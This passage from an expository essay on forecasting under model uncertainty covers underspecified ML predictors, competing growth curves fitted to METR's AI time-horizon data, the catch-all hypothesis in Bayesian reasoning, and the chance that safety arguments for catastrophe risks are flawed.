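These conditions do not determine forecasts far from the data. Suppose the loss were 0.0271x², so the machine produced 0.65x − 0.0271x². This curve also meets all four conditions, and it stays within about 0.01 of the true one for x from 0 to 4. At x = 6 it gives 2.92 and the true curve gives 3.00, but at x = 12 it gives 3.9 and the true curve gives 4.9. To choose between them, an analyst would need to know how friction grows at high effort. O'Hagan accepts that extrapolation needs even better prior knowledge than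 estimating the parameter does.

The prior supplied part of the answer, because the engineer knew the direction of the error and where it vanished, but the number came from the measurements. The engineer's knowledge could also be wrong. If the machine had another fault that wasted effort even at very small x, the same conditions would give a confident but biased estimate of efficiency. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, criticizes methods from applied mathematics for leaving out uncertainty about a model's structure, which amounts to assuming that δ is zero everywhere.

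### Predictors that tie on held-out data

Parameters can also be confounded even when the model class is correct. In a simple model of an epidemic, each infected person infects others at a rate a per day and recovers at a rate b per day. While few people have been infected, the number of cases grows at the rate a − b. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.1 in one version, and a = 0.4 and b = 0.3 in another, cases grow by about 10% a day in both, so early case counts cannot distinguish them. However, at the peak, 15% of the population is infected at once in the first version and 3.4% in the second. Data on how long people stay infectious would distinguish the two versions, because the duration is 10 days on average in the first and 3.3 days in the second.

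D'Amour and colleagues call a learning problem underspecified when many predictors do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently under other conditions. Their 2020 paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, uses an epidemic model to illustrate the problem. They also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The classifiers had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on artificially degraded images. The team found similar differences in medical imaging and language tasks.

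In an extreme case reported in 2019, McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs of sentences that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

Researchers have since disagreed about how often this matters. Miller and colleagues found in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that image classifiers with higher held-out accuracy usually had higher accuracy under changed conditions, so held-out accuracy is a useful guide for many shifts. Teney and colleagues (2022) showed that the relationship sometimes reverses on real data sets. In those cases, a developer who keeps only the models with the highest held-out accuracy would discard the most robust ones.

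A deep ensemble can expose this uncertainty only where its members disagree on the unfamiliar cases.

### The length of tasks that AI systems can complete

A forecast of a trend is always an extrapolation, because nobody has data from the future. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a trend that many people use to forecast progress in AI. METR estimates each system's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete with 50% probability, measured by the time a skilled person needs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes a version of METR's test that contains 228 software tasks. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes.

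METR assumes that the probability p of success on a task of length t follows

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,(\log h - \log t),$$

where h is the system's 50% horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR then plots the logarithm of h against each system's release date and fits a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth. The forecast therefore depends on two assumed forms, one relating success to task length and one relating the horizon to time.

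Alex Barry examined the choice of success curve in a 2026 research note for METR. The logistic curve implies almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. Fitting the curve to these failures makes it less steep, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When Barry changed the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

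The estimates for this system differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80% across a range of reasonable curves. The choice of tasks mattered more, with confidence intervals that often extend by a factor of two in each direction. Barry roughly estimates that correcting errors in the human times might lower the leading systems' horizons by about 30%, though anything from 0% to 60% is possible.

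Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. Difficulty for AI systems barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

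Most of these choices have little effect on the growth rate. If all the horizons are too high by the same factor, their logarithms are all too high by the same constant, and the slope of the line stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

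An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, those tasks would look too short. METR (2026) reported that only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than 8 hours had measured human times, and that changing the set of tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

### Growth curves that fit the same data

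*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's results. The linear curve is exponential growth of the horizon, the quadratic and power-law curves allow growth to speed up, and the saturating curve levels off. They fit about equally well. The forecasts, with 95% intervals, are for the date when the 50% horizon reaches 125 years:

| Growth curve | Average forecast | 95% interval |
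|---|---|---|
| Linear | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | almost never reaches it | |

Each interval covers parameter uncertainty within one curve. The linear curve's interval is little more than two years wide, but choosing another curve can move the forecast by two and a half years or result in no forecast date at all. The analysis also included a curve that becomes infinite at some date, and the data hardly changed the prior for that date.

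One curvature parameter has a similar effect in a forecast by the AI Futures Project. The parameter, d, is the ratio of each doubling time of the horizon to the previous one. If d = 1, growth is exponential. If d is below 1, each doubling is faster than the last, and the horizon becomes infinite in a finite time. Thomas Kwa wrote in a note for METR that d can move the arrival of the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on its value.

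Suppose that the horizon has doubled six times in the past 24 months, and that three forecasters assume different values of d.

| d | First and last of the six doublings | Time for the next 12 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.1 and 3.0 months | 1.6 years |
| 1.0 | 4.0 and 4.0 months | 4.0 years |
| 1.1 | 3.1 and 5.0 months | 9.8 years |

Over those 24 months, the curves for d = 0.9 and d = 1.1 stay within about 40% of the exponential. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty in a single system's horizon, though data from many systems would constrain d somewhat. Twelve more doublings would multiply the horizon by about 4,000.

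*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, to 15 leading systems released up to November 2025. The fitted curve began to slow on 6 June 2025. Its squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison favours the sigmoid, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They minimized errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimized errors in its logarithm. Squared errors in minutes depend mostly on the longest horizons. A 10% error on a 120-minute horizon counts as much as predicting 16 minutes for a system whose horizon is 4 minutes. They also measured the fit on the same data they used for fitting. They say their aim was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are.

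### Reasons for preferring one curve

The measurements don't determine which curve is right, so forecasters base their arguments on how AI systems improve. These arguments serve the same purpose as the engineer's knowledge of friction, but are less certain.

The main argument that the horizon will grow faster than exponentially is that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an unlimited horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Kwa considers this a good argument. A related claim is that someone who can manage a project of several months needs few new skills to manage a longer one, so later doublings should be easier.

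The argument is weaker if long tasks fail because small errors accumulate. Suppose each hour of work has a 1% chance of an error the system cannot repair. The system would then complete a 69-hour task about half the time. Halving the error rate would double the horizon, but the horizon would be infinite only if the error rate were zero. Longer tasks in METR's test have more steps and tend to have harder ones, so we cannot tell from the results whether systems fail from lack of skill or from accumulated errors.

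AI can also speed up its own development. A METR study reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. If this feedback continues to strengthen, each doubling should take less time.

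Ge and colleagues argue for slower growth using a model in which a system's horizon is the product of two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for training in step-by-step reasoning. Each technique improves quickly and then levels off, so growth across a sequence of techniques can look exponential only while new ones keep arriving. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown based on spending. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains systems on tasks by rewarding success, made up a sizable share of computing costs.

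Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that every exponential eventually levels off, but argues that forecasters often expect this too soon. When the underlying process is unknown, it recommends assuming that a trend will last about as long as it already has. For an AI trend that began in 2019, this gives about seven more years, with a 22% chance of ending within two. The estimate depends on the start date, since counting from the first reasoning models in September 2024 raises that chance to nearly 50%.

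### How the forecasts have fared

New measurements have tested several of these forecasts. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared GPT-5 with the faster-than-exponential curve in the scenario *AI 2027*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, METR's November 2026 update showed leading systems completing tasks that take a person about a work week, with the length of such tasks doubling every 3.6 months. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests a forecast for tasks that systems do without writing out their reasoning.

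| Forecast | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027* | 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025 | 25 minutes in August 2025 |
| Exponential trend in METR's 2025 study | 50% horizon of 167 hours in 2030 | about 40 hours in November 2026, on course for 167 in mid-2027 |
| Sigmoid fitted in February 2026 | ceiling of about 3.5 hours | 12 hours by March 2026 |
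| Slowdown in 2026 or 2027 | growth slower than tenfold a year | still about tenfold a year in November 2026 |
| Tasks without written reasoning | 7 minutes by 2028 | probably 15 to 40 minutes in 2026 |

A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling when its growth begins to slow. The best measured horizons around June 2025 were between 1.5 and 2 hours, so a sigmoid that began to slow then would have a ceiling of about 3 to 4 hours. Barry's lower estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which allow for other curves and errors in the human times, are still above 3.5 hours. The model with two sigmoids matched METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off, so the November measurements count against it too. Ge and colleagues could reply that new techniques arrived, as their theory allows, but the theory does not predict when techniques will arrive, so it cannot predict when growth will stop.

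The exponential form has held up better than the original estimate of its doubling time. METR first estimated a doubling every seven months, and its latest estimate is every 3.6 months. This can be described as a correction to the slope, but a slope that changes over time is also evidence against a single exponential. The earlier forecasters' intervals for the slope did not allow for such a change.

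Even people close to the measurements have revised their forecasts sharply. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written in early 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR replaced her end-of-year forecast of about 24 hours with a guess of more than 100. The November figure of about 40 lies between the two. She also doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure the true horizon. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

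The measurements mostly cover tasks whose results a computer can check, so applying the trend to other work is a further extrapolation. METR's update included some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found that none of the AI-designed evaluations were useful, and the AI systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

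Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap with OpenAI's data grew between June and October. Real work is less clearly defined than a test task, so some gap is likely even if the trend is measured correctly. A constant gap, like a constant error in the human times, would push the forecast dates back without changing the growth rate. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 18 months. A growing gap means the horizon for real work is increasing more slowly than the extrapolated one, and the benchmark trend alone cannot show how much more slowly.

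## The models nobody has listed

Forecasters chose the growth curves they fitted to METR's measurements, so each forecast leaves out any curve that nobody thought of. The same is true of Draper's twelve oil scenarios and six Challenger structures. A forecaster could set aside some prior probability for "other", but Draper asks how much a forecaster should have given to an event like the 1973 OPEC oil embargo several years before it happened, and where that probability should have gone. His answer is "This problem has no solution".

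Suppose a forecaster in 1980 had set aside 5% for "other" and kept Draper's distribution for the remaining 95%. That distribution gives a 1% chance of a price below $14 in 1986, so the listed scenarios contribute 0.95%. "Other" could add between 0% and 5%, depending on whether the unlisted events would raise or lower the price. The chance of a price below $14 is therefore between about 1% and 6%, and the forecaster can't narrow the range without saying what the unlisted events are.

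Draper quotes the statistician George Barnard's remark that people have to suppose, when they make a decision, that they have covered all the possibilities, but should stay ready to notice later evidence that they had not. Bayes' rule alone does not allow this, because a possibility with zero prior probability still has zero probability after any evidence.

### The catch-all hypothesis

Philosophers call the "other" category the catch-all hypothesis. This is the hypothesis that none of the listed ones is true, so adding it makes any list complete. But Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, and the catch-all has no definite likelihood. It includes unlisted hypotheses under which the data would be almost certain and others under which they would be almost impossible.

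Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. All five dishes test positive. The probability of this result is 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one.

Suppose the inspector had given the catch-all a prior probability of 1% and split the rest equally between the two listed hypotheses. The table shows how the result depends on the likelihood of the catch-all.

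| Probability of five positives under the catch-all | Posterior, careless kitchen | Posterior, none of the above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nearly 100% | 0% |
| 0.00032 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 86% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 98.4% |

The inspector cannot determine from the data which row is right. In every row, however, the careless kitchen is 3.2 million times as probable as the careful one, because the catch-all's unknown terms cancel when the inspector compares two listed hypotheses.

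Abner Shimony, who used the catch-all in a 1970 account of scientific reasoning, suggested giving it no numerical probability. John Earman later described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all, each taking some of its probability. He was not satisfied with this picture, because later theories would have to start with smaller and smaller probabilities, and because he thought it described scientific revolutions poorly.

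### Admitting a new hypothesis

The five positives make the inspector suspect that the test strips are contaminated, in which case every test would be positive. A standard Bayesian has no way to add this hypothesis after the start. Wenmackers and Romeijn's "open-minded Bayesianism" adds a rule for it:

1. Take a prior for the new hypothesis out of the catch-all, as if the hypothesis had been on the list from the beginning.
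2. Reduce the priors of the old hypotheses by a common factor, so that the ratios between them stay the same.
3. Apply Bayes' rule to the enlarged list, using the data already collected.

With equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. But this result depends on the prior for contaminated strips, which the inspector chooses after seeing the data. If that prior were one in 10,000 and the two original hypotheses split the rest equally, the careless kitchen would be more likely, at about 62% to 38%.

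Between such additions, the inspector ignores the catch-all and calculates as usual. Every probability then depends on the current list. With equal priors, contaminated strips get a probability of 99.97%, but only assuming that one of the three hypotheses is true. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation. Their rule also includes no criterion for when to look for a new hypothesis, although they suggest that a very low likelihood under every listed hypothesis is a typical reason to do so.

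Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) found in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that an open-minded Bayesian may not end up making the right forecasts, even after the truth is on their list of hypotheses, if people keep proposing hypotheses that fit the past data too well. A standard Bayesian whose list contains the truth will almost certainly end up making the right forecasts.

Suppose a coin is fair and the observer's list of hypotheses includes the fair coin. After 20 tosses, somebody proposes a new hypothesis, that this exact sequence was bound to happen and that each later toss has an 80% chance of heads. The sequence had a probability of about one in a million under the fair-coin hypothesis and 1 under the new one. Even with a prior of one in 1,000, the new hypothesis is now about 1,050 times as probable as the fair coin, so the observer forecasts heads at about 80%.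 The fair coin typically needs about 31 more tosses to become equally probable, and by then somebody can propose another hypothesis of the same kind. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that this cycle can repeat forever, even if the priors of all the new hypotheses add up to a small fixed total.

This cannot happen if the number of new hypotheses is limited, and Sterkenburg and de Heide concede that real scientists would hardly keep adding hypotheses without a reason. A computer program that writes candidate models after seeing the data might keep adding them without one.

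Their remedy is to treat a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past data as well as the observer did. The hypothesis then gains probability only by predicting new data better than the observer does. This blocks the false hypotheses about the coin, but the five positive tests also no longer count in favour of contaminated strips. An inspector who gave that hypothesis a probability of one in 10,000 would need six more positives before it became more probable than a careless kitchen, since each positive multiplies its odds by five. This caution seems right for hypotheses that somebody made up to fit the data, but contaminated strips were a real possibility before the first test.

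### Theories that scientists had not thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in a 2006 book, *Exceeding Our Grasp*, that scientists have good reason to think their lists are incomplete. The argument has four steps:

1. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than every rival they can think of.
2. In the past, they repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of the time supported about equally well, and that later scientists thought of and accepted.
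3. Today's scientists are like earlier ones in this respect.
4. Therefore there are probably alternatives to today's theories that the present evidence supports equally well and that nobody has thought of.

The physicist Pierre Duhem raised this worry before Stanford did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Duhem argued that evidence against the theory that light consists of particles could not prove that it consists of waves, because light might be something else altogether. Quantum physics later described light in a way that matched neither theory.

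Philosophers had also tried to prove that every theory has rivals that no evidence could rule out. The historical argument does not depend on such rivals, and Stanford found most of them unconvincing. They amount either to general scepticism, such as the idea that powerful beings control our experiences, or to an existing theory with an added claim that doesn't change its predictions, such as Newton's laws plus the claim that the whole universe is moving at a particular constant speed.

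Stanford's argument also differs from the older pessimistic induction, which infers from the falsity of many past theories that present ones are probably false too. Stanford's induction is about theorists, not theories, as Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023) explain in *Conceiving the Inconceivable* and Muntean (2025) also points out. This matters because a defender of current science can say that present theories are much better than past ones, but would find it harder to say that present scientists have much better imaginations.

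Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, nevertheless describes the argument as a combination of the two older problems, with a historical part of the same form as the pessimistic induction. Other critics object to particular steps:

- **What counts as a failure.** *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* argues that it is unclear what makes an overlooked theory "relevant", and that no simple definition leaves the induction as strong as Stanford needs.
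- **Individuals and communities.** Even if individual scientists failed to think of an alternative, it does not follow that science as a whole will.
- **Bare possibility.** Philip Kitcher and others say that they will doubt a theory when somebody produces a serious rival, and not before.

Whether today's scientists resemble earlier ones may also be a matter of degree. Dellsén argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the chance of an undiscovered rival depends on how the scientific community is organized and how long ago it accepted the theory. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a theory has a serious rival, and an 80% chance that scientists would have found such a rival by now. If they have found none, the chance that one exists falls to 17%. If there was only a 10% chance that they would have found it, the chance that one exists is still 47%. Finding no rival is therefore much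 stronger evidence that none exists after a long and varied search than after a short search by people who think alike.

In *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, Magnus (2009) defends Stanford's argument against Chakravartty's suggestion that it is a distraction, and uses it to explain why science has a mixed record. Such a record would justify more doubt about some theories than others.

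For prediction, an unlisted theory matters only if its forecasts differ from those of the listed ones. An eclipse can be predicted without knowing whether the universe as a whole is moving. An unlisted theory is harmful when it fits all the evidence so far but differs from the listed ones in untested cases. History might help in estimating how often such theories turn up, and so how much probability to give "other", but it is little guide to what they would predict.

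### The chance that an argument is flawed

Draper's two questions are easier when the forecast concerns a single event that either happens or does not. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider reports that give a catastrophe a very low probability. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the report's argument is sound. The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability that a decision maker needs is

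$$P(X) = P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A) + P(A)\,P(X \mid A),$$

where ¬A means that the argument is flawed. P(¬A) is the amount of probability set aside for "other", and P(X | ¬A) says where it goes.

Suppose that the report says one in a billion, that the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe would have a one in 1,000 chance if it were. The total is

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} + 0.999 \times 10^{-9} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6},$$

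or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the probability that the argument had been flawed would be 99.9%. The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks. If the report had said 10%, the same two numbers would change the total by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

Ord and colleagues consider the usual division into model and parameter uncertainty too crude for this purpose because it leaves out calculation mistakes and failures of the background theory. They instead divide an argument into its theory, model and calculations, each of which has failed in practice.

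| Part of the argument | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Theory | Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it |
| Model | The designers of a 1954 nuclear test predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they neglected the contribution of lithium-7 |
| Calculation | NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric |

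To estimate P(¬A), Ord and colleagues cite a study of retracted biomedical papers. It estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so this range is more likely to be too low than too high, although error rates may differ between fields.

Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven put the chance of producing a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. If each of its roughly 30 steps had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the analysis would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

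The safety case was flawed because it took the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural high-energy collisions as evidence of safety, when nobody could have observed the destruction of their own planet. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005. They corrected the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. This example supports Ord and colleagues' claim that experts miss serious flaws, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

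### Guessing the last term

One objection is that P(X | ¬A) is a guess, and Ord and colleagues agree that it is the hardest term to estimate. The table shows how much P(X) depends on it when the reported probability is one in a billion and the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed.

| Chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,001 in a billion |
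| 1 in 100,000 | 11 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.01 in a billion |

Leaving the term out is still a guess, because anyone who uses the reported figure as it stands assumes that the catastrophe would have a chance well below one in a million even if the argument failed. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the Challenger launch with risks from AI, argues that rough and contested probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is itself a choice. The Challenger engineers had no large trials to rely on either.

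This reply is a better reason to doubt the figure of one in a billion than to believe one in a million. The larger figure needs its own evidence, such as a plausible way for the catastrophe to happen. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping one won't destroy the world, but since we know of no way it could, not dropping it seems just as likely to, and the two risks cancel.

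The term matters most when the reported probability is smallest. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. A figure that small adds almost nothing to the total probability, which then depends almost entirely on the chance that the safety argument is flawed and the chance of disaster if it is. Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and its safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a value that low.

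Independent arguments are the best way to reduce the total. The collider's safety report gave three reasons why black holes would be harmless, each of which would hold even if the previous one failed. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if a tenth of the flaws in one also affect the other, that chance rises to one in 10,000. Shared errors limit the benefit of ensembles of neural networks in the same way.

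Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. If there were a 90% chance that readers should ignore their argument, the total probability would still be 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million.

### Sets of probabilities and worst cases

An analyst who does not want to guess a probability can use a range. In the example, if the chance of catastrophe given a flaw could be anything from 0 to 1, the total lies between one in a billion and about one in 1,000. Giving this range is more honest than giving a single number, but it may not settle what to do. Suppose a precaution costs one unit and prevents a loss of 10,000 units. It is worth buying if the probability is above one in 10,000, and the range includes values above and below that threshold.

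A cautious decision maker can act on the worst value in the range, one in 1,000, and buy the precaution. With the guess of one in a million, the expected loss is only 0.01 units and the precaution is not worth its price. Under the worst-case rule, the decision depends entirely on the least favourable assumption, however improbable it is. Draper mentions several such methods and notes that, in 1995, there was little evidence about how they compared with averaging in practice.

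John Tukey argued for a version of the worst-case approach in the discussion of Draper's paper. He would drop the models that the data make unreasonable and use the most conservative of the rest. Suppose that one reasonable model has a standard deviation of 5 and several others have 1, all with the same centre. An equal-weight average of the wide model and three narrow ones has a standard deviation of 2.6. With twelve narrow models it is 1.7. Tukey objected that adding narrow models should not make anyone more confident, since the wide one may be closest to reality.

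This protects against giving too little weight to a listed model, but not against leaving one out. A planner in 1980 who prepared for the lowest of the twelve scenario averages would have planned for oil at $29 a barrel in 1986, but the price was $13.

David Cox doubted that model uncertainty should always be expressed in numbers. His 1988 report on the likely number of AIDS cases in England and Wales gave the results of 11 models and discussed their strengths and weaknesses in two pages of prose. He thought that giving the models prior probabilities would have added "an air of bogus quantification". A prose discussion can describe what all 11 models leave out without assigning it a probability. But a health service still has to decide how many hospital beds to provide, and in choosing a number it weighs the models without showing how.
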